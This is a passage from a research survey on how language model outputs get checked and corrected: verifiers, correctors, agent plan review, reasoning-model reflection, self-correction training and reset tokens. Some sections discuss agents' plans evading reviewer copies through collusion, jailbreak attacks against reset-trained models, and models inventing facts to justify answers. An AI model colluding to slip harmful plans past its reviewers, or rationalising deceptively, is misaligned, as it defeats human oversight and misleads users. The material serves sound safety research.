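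Both models had 1.3 billion weights. On GSM8K, the corrector raised accuracy from 8.57% to 21.26%. Accuracy reached 24.22% when Welleck and colleagues applied the corrector only to wrong answers, which requires knowing the right answers in advance. These results imply that the corrector repaired wrong answers on 15.65% of the problems and spoiled right answers on 2.96%, about a third of those the generator had solved. The damage had little effect on overall accuracy because the generator had solved so few problems. If the generator had started at 80%, repairing the same share of wrong answers and spoiling the same share of right ones would have lowered accuracy by about 24 points.

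*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to ordinary chatbot answers. The researchers collected answers from several open models and had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise them to be more helpful, harmless and honest, leaving acceptable answers unchanged. They first trained the corrector, also called Aligner, to copy answers, so that it would start from the original and learn what to change. They then trained it to produce the revised answer from the question and the original. They built versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights and tested them on answers from 11 other models, without retraining for each one.

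The 7-billion-weight version raised harmlessness scores by an average of 23.8%. For helpfulness, the abstract gives an average gain of 68.9% and the main text gives 21.9%. The two figures come from different tests. In the detailed results, 68.9% matches the average for tests of empathy and of reasoning about dialogues, and 21.9% matches the average for two sets of safety questions.

Aligner also lowered the helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat by 6.6% on one of the safety sets, and GPT-4's score on a truthfulness test by 1.2%. Prompting GPT-4 to criticise and revise its own answers raised helpfulness more than Aligner did (26.6% against 17.5%), but Aligner improved harmlessness more.

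Ji and colleagues found that Aligner's early layers determine how much to change an answer and its later layers make the change. By strengthening or weakening the pattern of activations that corresponds to the amount of change, the researchers could move Aligner between copying an answer and rewriting it heavily. Aligner makes no separate yes-or-no decision to veto an answer. It writes out a complete answer every time, so even an unchanged answer requires a second round of generation. *Stream Aligner* (2025) works one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones.

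### A checker made of rules

The second stage can also be an ordinary program. *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Nye, Tessler and colleagues, 2021) describes a design based on the psychological theory of fast and slow thinking. A language model proposes the next sentence of a story, and GPT-3 translates the sentence into a simple logical statement. A program compares this statement with its record of the story so far. If Daniel has picked up the apple, the program rejects "Mary dropped the apple there", and the language model tries again.

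In 50 short stories of this kind, the program rejected 53.1% of the sentences that GPT-3 proposed. A later test used stories about families, with rules such as that nobody can be both the parent and the uncle of the same person, and allowed up to ten attempts per sentence. When a model wrote most of the story, checking raised the share of stories without a detected error from 36.4% to 93.5%. The checker itself detected the errors, so these figures leave out any error that its rules don't cover.

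A test with human readers is better evidence. Each reader saw a sentence the program had rejected and its replacement, and chose the one that made more sense. Readers chose the replacement 84% of the time for stories that began with human-written text and 79% for stories that began mostly with text from the model. When Nye and colleagues replaced the rules with a neural network that detects contradictions, the figures were 51% and 58%, and neither was clearly better than chance.

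Nye and colleagues had not trained that network for these stories, so the comparison doesn't show that rules beat learned checkers in general. Rules work well when a few facts matter and someone can write them down. They note that the method is much less useful for something like poetry, and that a person has to build the record and its rules for each new domain.

### Is checking easier than producing?

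Cobbe and colleagues justified their verifier partly by arguing that checking a solution is generally simpler than producing one. This depends on the task. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic versions of the claim.

The computational version of this argument is the strongest. Multiplying two primes to confirm that they give a certain number is far easier than finding them from the number. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to proofs. To produce a proof, a model must find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion among what may be a huge number of possible chains, but to check one, it only needs to confirm that each step is valid. Code with tests is similar, because running the tests doesn't require the ability to write the program, although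 a program may pass them and still fail on other inputs.

A language model that checks an answer in ordinary prose loses some of this advantage. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all 15. The models judged without reference answers or special training for the task.

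Verifiers rejected right answers more often on harder problems. This may be because a verifier tries to solve the problem itself, makes a mistake, and then rejects a right answer that differs from its own. Their ability to catch wrong answers didn't vary consistently with difficulty, but they caught a much smaller share of them when stronger models had written the answers.

More capable models don't always make more useful verifiers. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on very hard ones it helped only above a certain level. When the model writing the answers was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Verification helped most when the model writing the answers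 was weaker. When GPT-4o filtered their answers, the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%.

Checking a fact is easier for a model than stating it only when the model has seen enough about that fact. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight models on ten sentences about each. They tested whether the models could state each fact and whether they could check it by accepting the true version and rejecting a false one. The models learned to check the facts before they learned to state them, and at one stage they checked well above chance while stating almost nothing correctly. After training on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original facts also declined faster than their ability to check them.

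When the models had too little information about a fact, they could neither state it nor check it. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in large commercial models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, when they asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models both stated and checked widely reported facts well, especially recent ones. They did not do both well for lottery numbers from any year, which few people write about after the draw. A verifier cannot reliably detect an invented lottery number if it doesn't know the real one.

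Verifiers can also fail when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both as correct. The new training text didn't include a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and news reports often leave this out too. A verifier that accepts both answers could let through an outdated one from an older model.

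The share of wrong answers also affects how useful a verifier is. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of this trivial strategy when they measure how well a model checks facts.

For open questions, such as which of two essays is better, it is harder to tell whether checking is easier than answering, because there is no agreed correct answer against which to count false and missed vetoes. People do recognise good writing that they couldn't produce, and language models can prefer a stronger model's answer to their own.

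A model that writes answers and a model that criticises them may make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same text, but evidence on how much this matters is limited. Zhou and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lu and others, which found that checking was particularly effective when the two models came from different families. Families differ in design as well as in training data, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

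Checking can still help when the same model wrote the answers and the verifier's training data. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the GSM8K solutions that Zhang and colleagues tested and the checks they used to train their verifier, yet the verifier helped a great deal. They had shown Gemini correct solutions, which gave it information it might not have had on its own.

### Reviewing an agent's plan before it acts

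An agent uses a language model to make plans and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, so a missed veto can lead to a harmful action instead of bad text. Seth Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent* proposes that a separate call to a language model should review each plan before the agent acts on it. AutoGPT was the best-known agent of this kind when he wrote it.

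His argument assumes that language model agents may well be the first AI systems to match people across most kinds of work. These agents write their plans in ordinary language, so another copy of the model can examine those plans. The copy starts without the conversation that led to the plan, so anything in that conversation that misled the planner can affect the copy only through the plan's wording. To cause harm deliberately, the planner would have to get its plan past several other copies.

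The review could begin with the questions of how the plan might fail and what its worst side effect could be. Fresh copies would then estimate how likely each problem is, and the system would average their estimates. It could then revise the plan or, if the danger exceeded a set threshold, ask a person to decide. Herd contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers to create training data. His reviewer would instead veto or change a plan the agent is about to carry out.

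Herd expects developers to adopt such reviews even if safety isn't their main concern. They will want to check whether a plan is likely to work, because agents that pursue bad plans waste money and fail at their tasks. Once that check exists, adding questions about harm takes little extra work. But he acknowledges that developers will dislike a reviewer that uses too much computing power or vetoes too many plans.

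The main objection is that a fresh copy has the same weights as the planner and may share its faults. Persuasive wording in the plan could mislead the copy, or the copy could go along with a harmful plan.

Herd accepts that language models have serious blind spots but argues that better procedures can work around them. His example is Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores and evaluates several lines of reasoning. This method raised GPT-4's success rate on the "game of 24" from 4% to 74%. He adds that outside tools can help with mathematics and spatial reasoning. Developers can make collusion harder by keeping each copy's memory short and using different models as reviewers. He concedes that better models and tools will help the planner as well as the reviewer.

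The game of 24 is a weaker example than it seems, because the player combines four numbers to make 24 and simple arithmetic settles whether the answer is right. Predicting a plan's worst side effect is much closer to an open question, where there may be no reliable way to check the reviewer's judgment. The finding that checking works particularly well across model families more directly supports using a different model as the reviewer.

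Herd doesn't think internal review is reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised. Even a reviewer that kept the agent to its stated goals might interpret those goals differently from the people who wrote them. He would therefore combine internal review with safety training, explicit instructions about acceptable behaviour, and outside review of the agent's reasoning by people and other AI systems.

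## Whether reasoning models overturn their own first answers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. These chains contain many phrases such as "Wait" and "let me check", as if the model had its own second stage. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this checking changes the answer.

### What happens after the first candidate answer

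The researchers collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion weights, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model read each chain and marked every line that answered the question. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, it would mark "so the ball costs 0.05" but not "let the bat cost x + 1.00". This model only had to recognise answers, not solve the problems. A program then checked each marked answer against the solution. People reviewed 426 of the marked answers and agreed with 94% of the markings.

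Kang and colleagues counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where they had fewer errors to correct.

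These percentages understate how often reflection corrects a wrong answer, because they also count reflections that start from a right one. In another of their experiments, a small model trained to detect candidate answers was used to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so further reasoning had been removing up to 3.8 points of a 19.1% error rate, or about a fifth of the errors. On Math500, the easiest set, accuracy fell by 3.0 points and the error rate at the first candidate was 5.6%, so reflection may have removed about half of the errors. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, since the detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it reached an answer.

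Stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of the tokens. Kang and colleagues then added a second small model, which used the question to determine whether to allow up to three candidates. This version saved 24.5% of the tokens and lost 2.9 points of accuracy.

### Changes of course before the first candidate

The main objection to this evidence is that the models had already written between about half and five-sixths of their tokens when the first candidate appeared, so it isn't a quick answer. A model might have considered 10 cents, dropped it without stating it as an answer, and then written 5 cents as its first candidate. Kang and colleagues' method would record no correction in that case.

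d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the chain of thought. They trained three small models with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o label more than a million chains from different stages of training. A chain counted as containing a shift only if it had an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a real change of method. Only 6.31% of chains did, and shifts did not become more useful as training went on.

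Chains with a shift were also less accurate. On mathematics problems, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of chains with a shift and 32.7% of chains without one. But shifts may be more common on hard problems, which would produce a gap even if changing course did no harm. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared chains for the same problem, the gap shrank from about 18 points to 8. The remaining gap could arise because models change course when an attempt is already going badly. How often leading models shift is unclear, because the paper gives DeepSeek-R1's rate as 4.96% in one place and no more than 0.25% in another.

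Asking for a second attempt worked better than waiting for the model to change course on its own. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each problem again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Across 320,000 pairs of attempts at mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. The gain was larger when the model had been most uncertain on its first attempt.

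That success depended on how often the model was wrong at first. By calculation, the second attempt repaired about 23% of wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of right ones. At those rates, a model that started with 80% accuracy would lose about 14 percentage points. A better model would probably spoil fewer right answers, but the result doesn't show that the instruction is safe to use everywhere.

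An early mistake can also affect the rest of the reasoning. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, defined the first step as everything before the model first wrote "Alternatively". They had two models give an answer based on that step alone, then compared it with the answer after full reasoning. On competition problems, final accuracy was 40% lower when the first step led to a wrong answer. On the easier problems in the set, it was still 33% lower. Part of this correlation may reflect differences in difficulty within each group of problems.

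### Direct answers compared with reasoned ones

Another approach is to compare the answers a model gives with and without reasoning. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) did this with two models and counted how often a wrong direct answer stayed the same after reasoning.

| Test | Model | Direct answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that came back unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
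| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Qwen3-8B | 52.29% | 26.23% |
| | Qwen3-Next-80B | 41.43% | 32.41% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Qwen3-8B | 42.00% | 61.90% |
| | Qwen3-Next-80B | 37.50% | 58.67% |
| DetectBench (linking clues in a text) | Qwen3-8B | 43.53% | 35.54% |
| | Qwen3-Next-80B | 39.07% | 34.86% |

Between 38% and 74% of the wrong direct answers changed, though some changed to other wrong answers. Reasoning overturns quick answers far more often than one might expect from Kang and colleagues' figures for late reflections. The larger model made fewer errors at first than the smaller one but kept a similar share of them, so it was no better at overturning its errors.

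Shen and Yao describe the unchanged errors as a preference that persists through reasoning. The same pattern would appear if the question were too hard and both attempts failed for the same reason. Two unrelated wrong answers will also often match in a multiple-choice test with few options.

It is also uncertain whether a "direct" answer comes without reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* found that models often keep reasoning after being told not to. Even under a strict instruction to give only the answer, 62.00% of responses to open-ended questions contained visible reasoning. The figure was only 5.39% on multiple-choice questions, including MMLU-Pro, so Shen and Yao's comparison may be less affected if their instruction was equally strict.

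*Thinking Inertia* also forced four models to answer immediately by starting their replies with "The answer is". Accuracy on open-ended mathematics problems fell to 32.76%, from 83.78% with thinking switched off but no forced opening. On yes/no questions, it fell only from 83.85% to 74.66%. Some replies went on to revise the forced answer, but the paper did not count these revisions. The 51-point drop suggests that accuracy on open-ended problems depends heavily on the written steps, though the unusual format may account for some of the drop.

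Where reasoning helps little, a model's answer may be fixed before the reasoning starts. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict five small models' final answers to two-choice questions from their activations just before they began to reason. None of the five was a specialised reasoning model. On three of the four tasks, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 in all but one case. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped most, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88. One model's accuracy on that task rose from 65.4% without reasoning to 89.6% with it.

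To test whether these activations influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues pushed them towards the opposite answer while the model was writing. The model often changed its answer and then supported the new one with invented facts, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. In both cases, the model used its reasoning to justify an answer rather than check it. The effect was much weaker in the one reasoning model they tried.

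A model's written reasoning can still overturn its early answer. Cox and colleagues took questions about anachronisms that models had answered correctly and replaced the models' correct reasoning with mistaken reasoning. Every model then changed its answer, wrongly, more than half the time.

### Choosing between an earlier and a later answer

A model that reaches the right answer may later abandon it. Shen and Yao extracted an intermediate answer from Qwen3-8B at a point where the model was confident, then let it finish reasoning. When the final answer differed, they asked the model to choose between the two without telling it which came first. It chose the later answer 97.7% of the time on MuSR and 95.1% on MMLU-Pro.

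This preference held even when only the earlier answer was right. In those cases, Qwen3-8B picked the earlier answer 0% of the time on MuSR and 6.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro. The reported accuracies imply that, when exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the earlier one in about 53% of cases on MuSR and 37% on MMLU-Pro. On MuSR, further reasoning therefore changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as it changed wrong answers to right ones.

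More attempts by the same model may not help either. Shen and Yao sampled 20 answers to each question and found that when the majority was wrong, the wrong answers tended to agree with each other. They express the chance of a majority vote succeeding through a "truth margin":

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Here p is the share of attempts that are right, and κ is the share of wrong attempts that give the most popular wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If half of its wrong attempts give the same answer, Δ is 0.40 − 0.30, or 0.10, and a vote over enough attempts will pick the right answer. If 90% of them do, Δ is 0.40 − 0.54, or −0.14, and extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. Wrong attempts agreed more in larger models and in those designed for reasoning.

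Shen and Yao therefore consulted three other models when the intermediate and final answers disagreed. These models solved the question without seeing either answer. Average accuracy rose by 3.05 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.45 with Qwen3-8B. Two of the three outside models were much larger than the original model, so their greater ability may explain part of the gain.

### The blind spot for a model's own errors

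A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or it may have the knowledge but not check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by placing the same error, such as 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A model may correct the error in the user's message but not in its own reply.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

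1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors attributed to the user but 20% of those attributed to itself, its blind spot is 75%, because its recovery rate falls by three quarters. The average blind spot across 14 models not specially trained to reason was 64.5%. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions.

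Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. It brought ordinary models close to the accuracy of their reasoning counterparts, as these averages over the three sets of errors show:

| Ordinary model → reasoning counterpart | No prompt to check | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
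| phi-4 → phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off → on | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning collections he examined, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections of chains written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write example answers usually leave out their mistakes, so the ordinary collections contain few examples of someone making a mistake and then fixing it.

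The 64.5% figure covers errors that Tsui inserted himself, many of them easy to spot, so it does not show that models could fix most of the errors they normally make. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to spot the rest. Every item in the main benchmark also starts with an error, so the results cannot show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. The similar instruction that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used spoiled almost half as many answers as it repaired.

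*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical explanation for the blind spot. It treats an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations, which grows or shrinks as the model writes. The spectral radius, ρ, measures this growth. In this theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the disturbance then doesn't fade. A word such as "Wait" triggers correction if its relative effect on the activations, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

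The argument has serious gaps. It treats an error in the user's message as ordinary text and an error in the model's reply as a disturbance, but in Tsui's experiment both are ordinary text and only the speaker label differs. The algebra in the proof also gives the opposite condition, requiring κ to be below the stated value. Petrova and Vejsiu account for the effect of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value.

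Petrova and Vejsiu report blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5% for two ordinary models, and 9.8% and 7.4% for two reasoning models, which fits the predicted pattern. But these four figures average about 36%, while their main comparison gives 64.5% as the starting value for the same models, so their measurements don't settle the matter. Tsui's account has better support, because he changed the training data and observed the effect.

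### Training a model to correct itself

If a lack of examples causes the problem, fine-tuning a model on chains that contain corrections should help. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such chains written by a reasoning model, and the blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. Over 98% of the chains came from outside mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit of checking.

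Kang and colleagues got a less encouraging result for models' own mistakes. They made six training sets from reasoning chains in which the right answer appeared more than six times, cutting the chains after the first candidate answer for one set, after the second for the next, and so on. The sets had the same number of tokens but different amounts of reflection. Models trained on the most reflective set scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the least reflective. Better first candidate answers accounted for 3.75 points and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. Kang and colleagues suggest that extra reflections expose the model to more ways to solve a problem, which improves its first attempt.

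Those chains mostly confirmed right answers, so they contained few examples of correction. To address this, Kang and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 6,000 problems that each had two chains, one with a real correction and one with only confirmations. They varied the share of problems with the corrective chain from 0% to 100%. The share made no consistent difference to accuracy. In all the resulting models, the chance that a right candidate followed a wrong one was between 3.6% and 5.9% and did not rise with the share of corrections.

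The two studies are compatible. Tsui started with a model that rarely checked itself and got it to do so regularly, which was enough for it to catch inserted errors. In Kang and colleagues' second experiment, every training chain already contained some checking, whether or not it led to a correction. Adding more successful corrections did not help the models find errors they had just failed to notice.

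*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, the 2024 paper that introduced the SCoRe method, gives two reasons why training a model to imitate examples of self-correction tends to fail. The mistakes in the examples may differ from the ones the model makes itself. The model can also imitate the examples fairly well by improving its first attempt and then repeating it with little or no change.

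SCoRe has the model make two attempts at each problem and trains it on its own mistakes. In the first stage, the training rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. This prevents the model from simply moving all of its improvement into the first attempt. In the second stage, the training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

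r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

With α set to 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for failing twice, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The bonus alone could favour a model that learns to answer wrongly first and then correct itself, which is one reason to limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. Most of SCoRe's benefit came from spoiling fewer right answers, as the earlier figures showed. Its 2026 successor, *Lifted State Policy Optimization*, reported more wrong answers corrected than right answers spoiled, though corrections were still uncommon.

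Both results come from models trained to improve an earlier attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer, seems to teach much less correction. Kang and colleagues compared two reasoning models before and after such training. In the 7-billion-weight model, the first candidate answer became 7.7 points more accurate, and the gain from reflection grew by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-weight model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't particularly favor correcting a wrong first answer over getting it right the first time.

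### Questions with tempting wrong answers

Mathematics problems may understate the value of reconsidering, because many of them don't have a single tempting wrong answer. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tested models on questions that do in a 2023 paper, which includes GPT-3's wrong price for the rice cooker. The later ChatGPT models usually avoided the tempting answer. They often wrote out their reasoning, but remained accurate when the researchers prevented this. Much of the improvement therefore came from better first answers rather than from overriding bad ones.

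Cryptic crosswords are a harder test of the same kind. A clue appears to mean one thing but contains hidden instructions for wordplay, so the solver has to give up the obvious reading. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that their smallest model solved 20.1% of clues when it changed strategy and 9.6% when it did not, the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. After they adjusted for differences between clues and for how randomly the model picked its words, the advantage was about 3 points and could have been due to chance. They also tried their instruction to reconsider on these clues. It corrected 5,380 answers and spoiled 5,004, so it helped very little overall.

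Researchers can also create a tempting wrong answer by writing it into a model's reasoning. Liao and colleagues took a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer directly, and put the rest at the start of the model's chain of thought, followed by "Alternatively". In another version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the working.

| Model | Final accuracy after a correct start | Final accuracy after an altered start |
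|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

Both models usually failed to recover from the altered solution. Qwen3-8B recovered more often than the DeepSeek model, but it also ended with a wrong answer more often after starting correctly. Its greater readiness to change course seems to have led to both more recoveries and more false vetoes.

Larger models may recover better from a flawed first step. Liao and colleagues built a benchmark of 53 competition problems, each with a flawed first step that two smaller models had failed to recover from. Most of the eight models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower when continuing from the flawed step than when starting fresh, a difference of only two to six problems. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest score, did no worse.

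Liao and colleagues couldn't run the same test on OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because outsiders can't insert text into those models' private reasoning. They had to put the flawed step in the user's message instead, where a model may treat it as someone else's mistake.

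## Models trained to take back what they have written

A reasoning model that rejects its first answer leaves the old text in place and writes more after it. This does little harm in a private chain of thought, but a user who receives dangerous instructions followed by "Wait" still has the instructions. Backtracking is meant to solve this by having software delete the text the model withdraws.

### The reset token

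Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave a model a single reset token. When the model emits it, the software discards the token and everything the model wrote before it, and the user receives only the rest. They suspected that it might be easier for a model to recognise unsafe text once it is partly written than to avoid starting it.

Each safety example in their training data had a prompt, a safe reply and an unsafe reply. They cut the unsafe reply at random points until Llama Guard 2, a guard model (a language model trained to label text as allowed or not allowed), judged the opening unsafe. This gave them an opening with something to recognise in it, but without pages of wasted text. They then fine-tuned the model to reduce a loss with two parts:

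loss = −log p(reset token, safe reply | prompt, unsafe opening) − log p(safe reply | prompt)

The first part teaches the model to reset after an unsafe opening. If the model gives the reset token a probability of 1% there, that token adds 4.6 to the loss, while at 90% it adds 0.1. The second part is ordinary training on safe replies. The unsafe opening appears only as input, so this step doesn't teach the model to write it.

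The next step was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. There were two kinds of pair:

| How the reply begins | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafely | Unsafe opening, reset, safe reply | The whole unsafe reply |
| Safely | The whole safe reply | Safe opening, reset, unsafe reply |

The two replies in a pair share an opening, which cancels out of the comparison, so training acts on what the model writes from the point where they diverge. The second kind of pair penalizes a needless reset only when an unsafe reply follows it, so the model can replace one safe reply with another without penalty. Zhang and colleagues mention a third kind of pair that would penalize such replacements, but they didn't try it.

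They tested two models on 1,033 prompts that ask for harmful content, with Llama Guard 2 labelling the replies:

| Training | Llama-3-8B: unsafe replies | Llama-3-8B: resets | Gemma-2-2B: unsafe replies | Gemma-2-2B: resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.3% | – | 10.6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and preference training | 5.2% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning with resets | 4.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
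| Fine-tuning and preference training with resets | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

The full method cut unsafe replies from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama (from about 55 prompts to 15) and from 10.6% to 6.1% for Gemma. The abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, but in the detailed results that is Gemma's final rate. Scores on a test of general helpfulness rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma. Llama Guard 2 also selected the training examples, so part of the gain may come from the models learning that classifier's particular standards.

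Models fine-tuned only by imitation rarely reset in replies they had begun themselves. They had learned the skill, though, because they reset 57% to 67% of the time when an attacker supplied the unsafe opening, as the training examples did. Preference training then made resets common in the models' own replies.

### How many resets were needed

The reset rates after preference training are far higher than the rates of unsafe replies. Without resets, Llama produced unsafe replies to about 5% of the prompts, but after preference training it reset on half of the prompts. If its first attempts were about as unsafe as the ordinary model's replies, only about one reset in ten prevented an unsafe reply. For Gemma, the figure would be about one in six. These estimates are rough because training may also have changed how the models begin their replies.

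Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets are false vetoes. In one of their examples, the model refuses a request with a joke, resets, and refuses again in plainer words. A false veto of this kind only wastes time, since both replies are refusals. On ordinary prompts the models almost never reset, so there is little sign that they discard useful answers.

On the harmful prompts, resets delayed the first token that the user keeps by about one second on average and cut the output of usable tokens by about 12%. Lowering the reset token's logit by 5 removed most of both effects and kept safety at a similar level, which suggests that many resets were unnecessary. Lowering it by 20 doubled the rate of unsafe replies to roughly 3%, still below the ordinary model's 5.2%. Either some resets continued at that setting or training had also made the first attempts safer.

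Resets helped more when the models chose their words with more randomness. At a standard randomness setting, the ordinary Llama model gave unsafe replies to 14.4% of prompts and the resetting model to 2.8%. With ten tries at each prompt, the ordinary model gave at least one unsafe reply to 66% of prompts and the resetting model to 16%. A persistent user could therefore still get harmful text from the resetting model fairly often.

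The resetting models also resisted four kinds of attack better than ordinary models did, including one designed to prevent resets. Attack success rates ranged from 62.5% to 85.0% against the ordinary Llama model and from 2.6% to 37.0% against the resetting version.

Under the most successful attack, Llama sometimes wrote unsafe text in its second attempt as well as its first. It reset in 84.5% of trials, yet the attack succeeded in 37.0%. Trials without a reset can account for at most 15.5 points of that, so in at least 21.5% of trials the model withdrew its first text and then wrote something unsafe. This is about a quarter of its resets, although Zhang and colleagues describe replies after a reset as almost always safe. They note that a provider could return a fixed refusal after every reset. This would prevent the unsafe second replies, but it would also turn every false veto on a harmless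 request into a refusal.

A later test on a reasoning model gave mixed results. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reset training with ordinary reinforcement learning on an eight-billion-weight model. On direct harmful requests, 84.4% of replies were safe with resets and 96.8% without. The model with resets did better on two sets of disguised requests, by 1.1 and 9.7 points, but was slightly less helpful on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Because the two versions were trained by different methods, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reset token.

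Peng and colleagues' own method, RECAP, trains a model to correct its reasoning without a special token. It plants unsafe reasoning at the start of the chain of thought for harmful prompts and overcautious reasoning for harmless ones, then rewards the model according to its final reply. The model has to abandon the planted reasoning to score well, so it practises correcting both missed vetoes and false ones. With RECAP, the model gave safe replies to 99.7% of the direct harmful requests. On one set of harmless requests that sound harmful, it was helpful 91.9% of the time, compared with 78.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 75.0% for resets.

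### Withdrawing only part of a reply

A reset is wasteful when most of the reply is good. If a model writes several pages of working code and then adds one offensive comment, a reset throws away the code too. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending passage.

In one example, an answer about what makes a good leader includes the sentence "He is smart and confident", which assumes that leaders are men. The model emits a backtrack token, copies out the sentence it wants to remove, emits a replace token and writes "They are smart and confident" before continuing the answer. Each safety policy has its own pair of tokens, so a developer can make one kind of correction rarer by lowering the logit of its token. A medical researcher, for example, might want to switch off a rule against giving medical information.

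Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 pairs of questions and answers, whose answers included harmful passages and their corrections. They then had versions of Gemma 2 9B continue 100 replies that began well and turned harmful partway through. The ordinary chatbot version produced harmful text in 52% of cases, a version trained to reset in 45%, and BSAFE in 9%.

This result shows that BSAFE handles harmful text in the middle of a reply, but it is weak evidence against the reset token. The reset model was trained with a related method by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, not the method of Zhang and colleagues. The test replies also had the same form as BSAFE's training examples, which gave BSAFE an advantage.

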